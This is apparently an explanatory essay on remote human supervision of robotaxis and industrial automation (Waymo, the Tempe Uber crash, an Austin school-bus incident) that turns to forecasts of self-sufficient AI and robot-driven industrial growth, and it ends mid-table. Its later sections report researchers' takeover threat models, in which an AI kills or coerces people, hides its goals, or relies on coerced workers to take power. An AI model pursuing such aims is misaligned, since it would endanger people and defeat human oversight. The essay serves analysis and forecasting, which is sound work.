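Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, notes that remote staff may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. If the car at the front of a line can't move, answering requests from the five behind it won't get them moving. Adding agents would help less in such a jam than the simple model predicts, unless someone also decides which requests to answer first. According to the SFCTA, Waymo has since created a system for prioritising problems.

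Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is partly right, since the cars drove as designed, but that design included the rule that made them wait for confirmation, and Waymo has responded mainly by changing the software. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert.

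Waymo has been less specific about its staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, one company manager said Waymo could add agents as demand rose, but another could not say how many people it had hired to handle surges. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argues that the power outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. The outage supports her at least in showing that a staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day may not be enough in an emergency.

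### From staffing to intervention rates

The mileage and staffing figures that Waymo published also limit how often its agents can be answering requests. At four million miles a week, with 70 agents on duty for all 168 hours, each agent-hour covers

4,000,000 / (70 × 168) ≈ 340 miles.

An agent who took 30 seconds per answer and never paused could give 120 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. That is about the highest rate the staffing could support. The true rate could be far lower, because agents may spend most of their shift waiting. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the assumed length of an answer and the assumed share of time that agents are busy.

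| Assumed time per answer | Busy 100% of the time | Busy 50% of the time | Busy 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles per answer | 1.9 miles | 19 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles | 57 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 23 miles | 227 miles |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 240. The 100% column is unrealistic because agents who were always busy would leave long queues, but the public figures don't show which of the other columns is closest to the truth. The calculation also leaves out requests that the cars resolve before an agent answers, so the total number of requests could be several times higher.

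A change in the number of vehicles per agent is just as ambiguous. A company could go from 43 vehicles per agent to 86 because its cars need half as much help, or because it has accepted busier agents and longer waits. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how long vehicles wait for answers, including on the worst days.

### What an operator costs per machine

The operator cost per machine falls quickly as each operator supervises more machines. This estimate assumes that a remote operator costs $30 per paid hour, including benefits, because the companies don't publish these costs. Paid breaks raise the cost of each hour worked. At May Mobility, an agent works for 6 hours and 55 minutes in a shift of 7 hours and 45 minutes, according to the company's letter to Markey. At that ratio, keeping one post staffed costs about $34 an hour. The cost per mile in the table assumes that a robotaxi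 averages eight miles an hour around the clock, which is what Waymo's mileage and fleet size imply.

| Machines per operator | Cost per machine-hour | Cost per machine-year, running nonstop | Cost per robotaxi mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $34.00 | $298,000 | $4.25 |
| 10 | $3.40 | $29,800 | $0.43 |
| 50 | $0.68 | $6,000 | $0.09 |

Going from one machine per operator to ten saves $30.60 per machine-hour, and going from ten to 50 saves another $2.72. Eliminating the operator then saves only 68 cents more. On the same assumptions, staffing Waymo's 70 posts would cost about $1 per ride. The real cost is probably lower, because about half of the agents work in the Philippines.

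The remaining requests may also take the longest. Suppose 90 out of 100 requests take ten seconds each and the other ten take two minutes each. If engineers eliminate the 90 short ones, the number of requests falls by 90%, but the time agents spend on requests falls by only 43%.

Companies with large fleets have good reason to automate rare problems that companies with small fleets leave to people. In the example with 3,000 vehicles and 50 busy agents, a problem behind 1% of the work occupies half an agent, at a cost of about $149,000 a year. If removing it cost $1 million, the company would take almost seven years to recover the money. With 30,000 vehicles and the same rate of requests per vehicle, it would take eight months, because the company pays for the software change once, while its spending on agents grows with the fleet.

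This comparison leaves out the cost of a surge. Keeping another 80 agents on duty all year, enough to handle the tripled demand in the earlier example, would cost about $24 million, more than the $21 million for the regular 70. They would have little to do on most days. A software change that stops the vehicles from all requesting help at once can therefore be worthwhile even if it saves almost no labour in a normal week. For example, Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights required little labour until a third of the city lost power.

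An owner with only a few robots may have too little work to keep a supervisor busy. If five robots together need help once a day, at unpredictable times, keeping one person on duty around the clock costs nearly $60,000 a year per robot for a few minutes of work a day. The owner could let the robots wait until morning, or pay a service that supervises robots for many customers.

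## Whether human supervision makes machines safer

A human supervisor is a waste of money, even at a few cents a mile, if the machine would be just as safe without one. Supervisors can also add errors. Psychologists studied both problems in chemical plants and cockpits long before robotaxis existed.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known reasons for doubt come from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, begins with engineers who regard operators as unreliable and try to design them out of the plant. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

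1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the ones they could not work out how to automate.
2. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so the job needs more skill than routine control did.
3. Skill fades without practice. A once-experienced operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target.
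4. Someone who has not been controlling the process does not know its current state. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
5. Somebody also has to notice the failure, and people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can do this for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Automation therefore gives operators a task that only someone already in control could do well. Bainbridge adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

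She was describing an operator who sits through long quiet stretches in one plant, and she accepts that frequent alarms would keep that operator in practice. Waymo's remote agents get practice from a fleet of thousands of cars, and they don't have to watch for trouble because the cars' software sends them requests. Their skills could still fade for the rarest jobs, such as moving a stranded car off a fast road.

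### Watching and taking over in the laboratory

Bainbridge takes her claim about attention from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who tested it for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

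Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results don't support a claim that strong, since his volunteers still caught nearly three in four double steps at the end of his two-hour test. But the double steps came every two and a half minutes on average, while someone who supervises good automation may wait weeks for a failure. A two-hour test can't show how well people watch for failures that rare.

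In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people were worst at catching a computer's mistakes when its reliability stayed constant and they had other work to do. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while a computer dealt with faults on the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about 33% of the faults the computer missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

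People also need time to take back control. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers sat in a simulated car that steered itself along a motorway at 70 mph until a prompt told them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. There was no emergency, so the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and his colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally responded less well.

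These results suggest that better software can improve safety by less than the drop in its error rate. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and an alert operator catches 99% of them, so one error gets through every 10,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it errs only every 10,000 miles, but the operator grows bored and catches only half of the errors. One error now gets through every 20,000 miles, so the car is only twice as safe even though its software is a hundred times better.

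The bored operator in this example still prevents half the accidents, so poor attention alone doesn't justify removing the operator. Poor attention becomes a serious danger when engineers wrongly rely on the operator to stay alert and leave out automatic protection.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

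| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see Herzberg | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
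| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because that could no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No emergency braking | Begins to steer left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and it discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

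Uber had built in the one-second delay to give the software time to drop a false alarm or the operator time to take over. If the car was travelling at 42 mph, braking immediately with the software's maximum force would, by a rough calculation, have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 15 and 25 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British test centre, later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of that model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

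The operator was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. The crash is imperfect evidence for Bainbridge, because the operator chose to watch television and didn't simply lose focus. But in the roughly ten months before the crash, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules, even though its supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cars.

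About five months earlier, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, who now had to note unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Parasuraman's volunteers had done badly with a similar combination. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg, so human supervision could have saved her, but Uber had done little to make sure its operators were paying attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, used a camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

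### The school bus in Austin

A person can also turn a machine's correct decision into a wrong one. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required approaching drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed:

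1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed, in the lane next to the Waymo.
4. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

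Nobody was hurt. When the NTSB published its preliminary account in March 2026, it had not determined why the agent was wrong. The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Four drivers had just gone past, which may have suggested that the signals were off. The agent also relied on the car's own cameras, so its view of the scene was not independent of the car's. The agent was in the United States, so the dispute over Philippine driving licences does not apply here.

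Whether asking a human agent about a school bus improves safety depends on what the car would do without an answer. Suppose cars encounter 1,000 school buses with active signals and agents give the wrong answer for 1% of them. If the cars would otherwise have waited until the signals went off, asking agents causes ten illegal passes. If the software would have wrongly driven on at 50 of the buses, letting agents decide reduces the errors from 50 to ten. If cars moved only when both the software and the agent determined that the way was clear, and their mistakes were independent, the expected number of illegal passes would be 0.5, but cars would wait longer behind buses that are merely parked.

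On 12 January, a Waymo car had stopped, and it moved after a remote worker gave it a false answer. The remote check most likely introduced the error, though the NTSB hasn't published what the software would have done without a reply.

Remote agents probably aren't the only reason Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before December 2025, when Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. The January incident came a month after that recall, and the NTSB is investigating another from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

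In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars break school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as a Waymo car, but one morning's traffic is too little to test his estimate.

### Accidents that supervisors prevent

Accident investigations give a one-sided view of supervision. If operators catch 99 dangerous errors and miss one, investigators will write a report about the one they missed. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber had trained them for this, but its software made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Some operators may well have prevented other crashes by braking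 in time.

Engineers can estimate how many accidents operators prevent by using the log of each takeover to simulate what would have happened without it. Waymo published such an estimate in 2020 for a little over six million miles in Arizona, almost all with a trained operator on board. Its cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects, most of them minor. In simulations without the takeovers, 29 more occurred. According to the company's own model of how everyone would have behaved, operators therefore prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. The software was much less mature than today's, which is probably why operators had to prevent so many.

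Supervisors are also useful after an accident. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that the car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked by itself and stopped almost immediately after the impact. A remote agent in Michigan could not have braked in time, but called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

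Bainbridge finds that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. This is the main reason to keep them for situations that designers did not foresee. But a system can request help only if it detects that something is wrong. At Tempe the car drove on without recognising Herzberg, so a remote agent who waited for requests would not have been alerted to her.

### Waymo's crash record

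Waymo's cars now drive with no one at the wheel, and researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers, appears to be the latest peer-reviewed comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a later, independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

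| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with a reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury | Those a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes per mile, for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places | Police-reported crashes per mile in the same urban areas, without freeways |
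| Main result | 79% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer crashes, and 81% fewer with injuries |

The 79% is Waymo's overall figure, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The greatest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

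The two studies cover nearly the same miles, and both rely on mileage and crash reports from Waymo, so their agreement mainly shows that the result holds under a different method. For the independent study, three researchers read the company's descriptions of hundreds of incidents and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. They found 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

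Injury figures favour Waymo partly because its cars often drive empty. Of the 64 cars, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers several operators, reports that among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had someone on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

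Little can be concluded about deaths from either study. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also points out that the IIHS study counts only collisions, not illegally passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

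The studies provide fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars, with no person at the wheel, crash less often than human drivers do on the roads where Waymo drives. The studies can't show whether a safety driver would reduce crashes further, because Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage.

The data also can't show how the cars would perform without remote help, which was available throughout. In federal crash reports, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator for its driverless cars even though it uses remote assistance, and the form doesn't distinguish remote advice from remote driving. Without remote agents, the cars might have made more risky decisions by themselves or stayed where they were. Standing still can also be risky. Jang finds that driverless cars were stationary at impact in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars.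 The data don't show whether any of the stationary driverless cars were waiting for an agent.

A company could learn more by recording whether an agent had given advice in the minute before each crash. It could then compare the crash rate after such advice with the rate after similar stops that the car resolved alone.

### Being answerable without watching

Erik Nieves, a co-founder of Plus One Robotics, argues that people should supervise even machines that rarely err, because someone must remain answerable for them. His company sells warehouse robots that people supervise remotely, so the argument also helps to sell its product. The argument still has some merit, because a low error rate does not help someone who does get hurt, and a robot cannot explain itself to a court, pay compensation or accept punishment.

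An injured person or a regulator needs an identifiable company, records of what the machine did, and someone with the authority to change it or take it out of service. None of these requires anyone to have been watching at the time. Ajin, for example, answered for its robot cell as a company. Waymo had to answer for its school-bus violations through a recall, although no one monitors its cars continuously.

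Human supervision can shift blame away from those with the most control. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. The website Visual Expert calls this surprising, since the NTSB had accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was responsible for watching television instead of the road, but she could not bring back the second operator or turn on Volvo's emergency braking.

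A company has a chance to prevent harm when it decides where its machines may run, what they do when uncertain, and when to withdraw them. This earlier chance weakens a better argument for watching in real time, which is that no one can fairly answer for harm they had no chance to prevent. A few duties do need someone within minutes, such as calling an ambulance or suspending a service, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut. A person on call with the power to act is enough for these. The law may still require more, as the EU's human-oversight duty does for some systems.

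### Matching the supervision to the failure

The time available to respond is the best guide to whether a person can help when a machine fails. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

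| What the person does | When it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watches continuously, ready to take over | The machine still errs often, the person has no other task, and someone checks that they are watching | Attention falls as the machine improves |
| Answers the machine's requests | The machine can wait safely and detects its own difficulty | A wrong answer releases a machine that had rightly stopped |
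| Reviews recordings and near misses | Someone does it regularly and can change the machine or withdraw it | It comes too late for the first victim |

Continuous human monitoring is most useful during testing, as Waymo's simulated collisions suggest. The changes Uber made after Tempe are sensible requirements for such monitoring. For a mature robotaxi, an agent who answers requests is probably more useful than a bored person in the driver's seat, but the agent should not make the final decision when a wrong answer could put a child in danger.

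One safeguard would be to ask two agents separately before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in one case out of 10,000. The real rate would be higher, since both would see the same images and might misread them in the same way. At $34 an hour, 30 seconds of a second agent's time costs about 28 cents.

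## Whether AI could run its own physical supply chain without people

A robotaxi can drive without a person at the wheel, but depot workers charge it, and far more people generate its electricity and make its chips. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has tried to forecast when AI could do without all of them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines the term as a set of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

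Ability alone would not meet Cotra's definition. An AI might know how to run power stations through robots, but if people were still running the stations when everyone died, the AI would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks it is an advantage that her definition depends on deployment. She expects companies to automate each part of AI production soon after it becomes possible, with regulation and other obstacles delaying this by no more than a couple of years.

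### What the AI would have to operate

The supply chain behind today's AI has at least six parts:

- **Power:** keeping power stations and the grid working, and building more of them.
- **Data centres:** maintaining the buildings, replacing failed chips and adding new ones.
- **Chip plants:** making silicon wafers and etching circuits into them with lithography machines, which print the patterns with light.
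- **Mines:** digging up high-purity quartz for the wafers, and metals for almost everything else.
- **Transport:** moving ore, parts and finished machines between sites.
- **Robots:** building the robots that do all this work, and repairing them.

An AI population could grow for a while without new hardware by making its software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, it would need more of everything on the list.

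Machines already do some of the work in physical supply chains. Rio Tinto's mining trucks drive themselves, but people operate the excavators and service the fleet. At a FANUC plant, robots make other robots with only four workers on a shift, but the plant depends on suppliers of steel, magnets and electronics. To be self-sufficient, AI would need every part of the chain to work without people at the same time.

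In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages AI could reach in an industry. It reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce anything, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Adequacy in producing chips and power comes close to self-sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it, because the AI population would still shrink if its chips and robots wore out faster than it could replace them.

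### What happens to an AI that kills everyone

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. Some researchers fear that an AI whose goals conflict with people's might kill everyone to get them out of its way. If it did so before it was self-sufficient, it would not survive either.

AI Impacts, a research group, describes obstacles to an AI running its own supply chain without people. Power stations need staff and spare parts, and the processors that run most AI last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and their engineers learn much of the work from one another. An AI could not be sure it had mastered these skills until it had tried them. People would also notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its goals.

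A reader of the post objected that it overlooks partial workarounds, such as using spare chips. If chips failed at random after six years on average, 1% of them would still work after about 28 years. A small AI population that kept a source of electricity could therefore last for decades and use the time to learn what it still needed to know. That would be a large gamble, but an AI might take it if it cared little about its own future or overestimated its skills.

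Dependence on people doesn't rule out an AI takeover. An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep some people alive, but that wouldn't be a reason to leave them in charge. Cotra warns that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into doing the physical work, and might hold power securely while still relying on them. She therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures.

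### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that this will happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

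Lee relies partly on experience. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's sidewalk robots deliver lunches at an American university. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, he suspects because of repairs and thin profit margins. He adds that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, yet nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. These cases are good evidence that useful robots spread slowly when profits are modest, but weaker evidence about robots that could replace most manual workers, because investors would spend far more on those.

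### Brains, hands and repairs

Cotra believes that humanoid robots achieve little today mainly because of the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Lee doubts that the robots' bodies are good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can hold something firmly without crushing it, and he thinks no robot on sale comes close. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, suggested that engineers could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as some self-driving cars use lidar and radar to compensate for the limits of cameras.

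Teleoperation can help distinguish between the two explanations, because if a person can do a job through a robot's hands, the robot needs only better software to do it alone. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. This supports Cotra's view for many jobs. But it doesn't show that a robot could service a lithography machine, and a method that works slowly for one dangerous task may be too slow for a whole economy.

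Lee is also concerned about how long robot bodies last. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, which would allow about three minutes of downtime a month, compared with five hours at 99%. Agility claims to have reached 99.99% only in some specific applications.

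Frequent breakdowns are a serious obstacle to selling robots, but not necessarily to self-sufficiency. If each robot worked for a week and then needed eight hours of another robot's time, repairs would take about 5% of the robots' labour. A factory owner might prefer a human worker, but an AI with no people left wouldn't have that option. It would also have to make the spare parts, and replacing a worn elbow motor requires copper, magnets and bearings from other factories. Lee's point also matters before that stage, because companies won't build millions of robots that cost too much to repair.

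He expects them to buy simpler machines instead. A robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task cheaply if a person brings it the box of parts, so people and robots may keep working together for a long time. Cotra compares physical work with mental work. Programmers first wrote special software for arithmetic and chess, and later language models learned many tasks at once. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical jobs in the same way. The jobs at BMW and Erlangen are too narrow to show yet whether she is right.

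### Tacit knowledge

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that no one has written it down.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this know-how while the experts are still at work, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Cotra also thinks AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts the first reply, because he expects chip plants to have automated most routine tasks already and to keep people mainly for repairs. Replacing those people would save wages, but might not produce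 many more chips.

Collier counters that chip companies struggle to find trained staff for new plants, so automation could let them build more, even if each plant ran no faster. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable. This makes Cotra's first reply fairly convincing for chip plants, where the incentive is strong, but less so for their many small suppliers. At those suppliers, the same few people may have kept an unusual machine running for years, and automating their work would earn little. To automate it, AI would have to learn as well as Cotra supposes in the second reply.

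### How few people would be enough

Cotra also proposes an easier milestone, in which AI runs everything with the help of a small number of unskilled people. They would wear cameras and earpieces and follow AI's instructions. Lee agrees that this could come at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, if people were willing to live that way. But Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions.

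His reason is that the work is spread out. If a robot can do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. With a hypothetical 100,000 essential sites, keeping one person on duty at each around the clock would take about 420,000 people working 40 hours a week. Cotra's figure of thousands of people would therefore require AI to concentrate production in far fewer places, or to need people at most sites so rarely that travelling crews could cover them.

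Cotra and Lee also seem to be counting different things. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles and crawling under houses to connect cables, which a modern society needs but an AI population mostly would not. But the remaining workers would need food and medicine, and unless robots provided these, more people would have to. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra says that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover.

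### What would change their minds

For the next two to three years, Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoid robots are made, and whether general-purpose robots get better at handling small changes in their surroundings. If general-purpose robots stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs, and track that number as it falls.

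Lee would also watch how many humanoids there are, and especially what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were still poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that the work still needed people. Cotra disagrees with that conclusion because specialised machines could also reduce the number of people AI depends on.

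Most humanoids still go to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, so Lee's test would be more informative if it counted only robots that do paid work and also measured how many hours they run between repairs.

Cotra and Lee both think there could be routes other than humanoid robots. Cotra takes seriously the idea that a very intelligent AI could direct laboratory work and invent tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. He compares it with flight, where engineers can build an airliner but not a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird.

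### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

The debate does not settle how fast robots could multiply once they could do the work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a rapid expansion in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them from moment to moment and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from better work, three from better-run companies, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. In the second stage, networks of automated factories make the robots and machines for more such factories, so no single robot needs to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things, because small objects take less time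 to make than large ones.

The tenfold gain looks too high. Multiplying the first two factors probably counts some gains twice, since good companies tend to employ good workers. A later estimate for American manufacturing is also much lower. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts output per unit of input at a plant in the top tenth about 50% above the average, and attributes only about a third of such differences to things AI could improve.

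Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. In the first, they compare the value American manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment, which is about twice as large. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

The second method asks how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace does six times as much, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

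100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of six months, and adds that investors' money could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years, because new factories would be needed once existing ones are full, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would reduce the cost of labour.

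Both methods assume robots much better than today's. A robot that worked day and night at half a person's pace would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, even if it needed no repairs. Today's wages would also overstate the value of a robot's work once robots are common, because an hour of labour would then be worth less. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a doubling time of around a year in their main text, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

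They expect the pace to increase as robots become cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, they think the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, for example, the first three doublings might take a year each, the next three six months each, then three months each, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit within six years, which is impossible, so a physical limit must eventually stop the acceleration. From the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, they conclude that the shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks. Those rates show that complex things can be copied quickly in nature, but they don't show that anyone could build industrial machines that reproduce as fast.

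### An economy that doubles every year

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data in an article on the website AI Frontiers. He starts from US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for instance, buys ore, coal and electricity, and it needs a certain amount of machinery. From such figures, Binder calculates that physical output could double about once a year if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines.

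The principle is easiest to see with a single industry. Let each dollar of yearly output use up *a* dollars of materials and *d* dollars of replacements for worn-out equipment, and require *k* dollars of equipment in place. The rest of the output can go into new equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*.

With invented values of *a* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.6, *g* is 0.67 a year, and output doubles every 0.69/0.67 ≈ 1.03 years. The full calculation does this for all the industries at once and finds the fastest-growing mix, which contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

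The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the article, shows how the doubling time changes as the assumptions become more realistic. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, plants run as today | Doubling time, plants run day and night |
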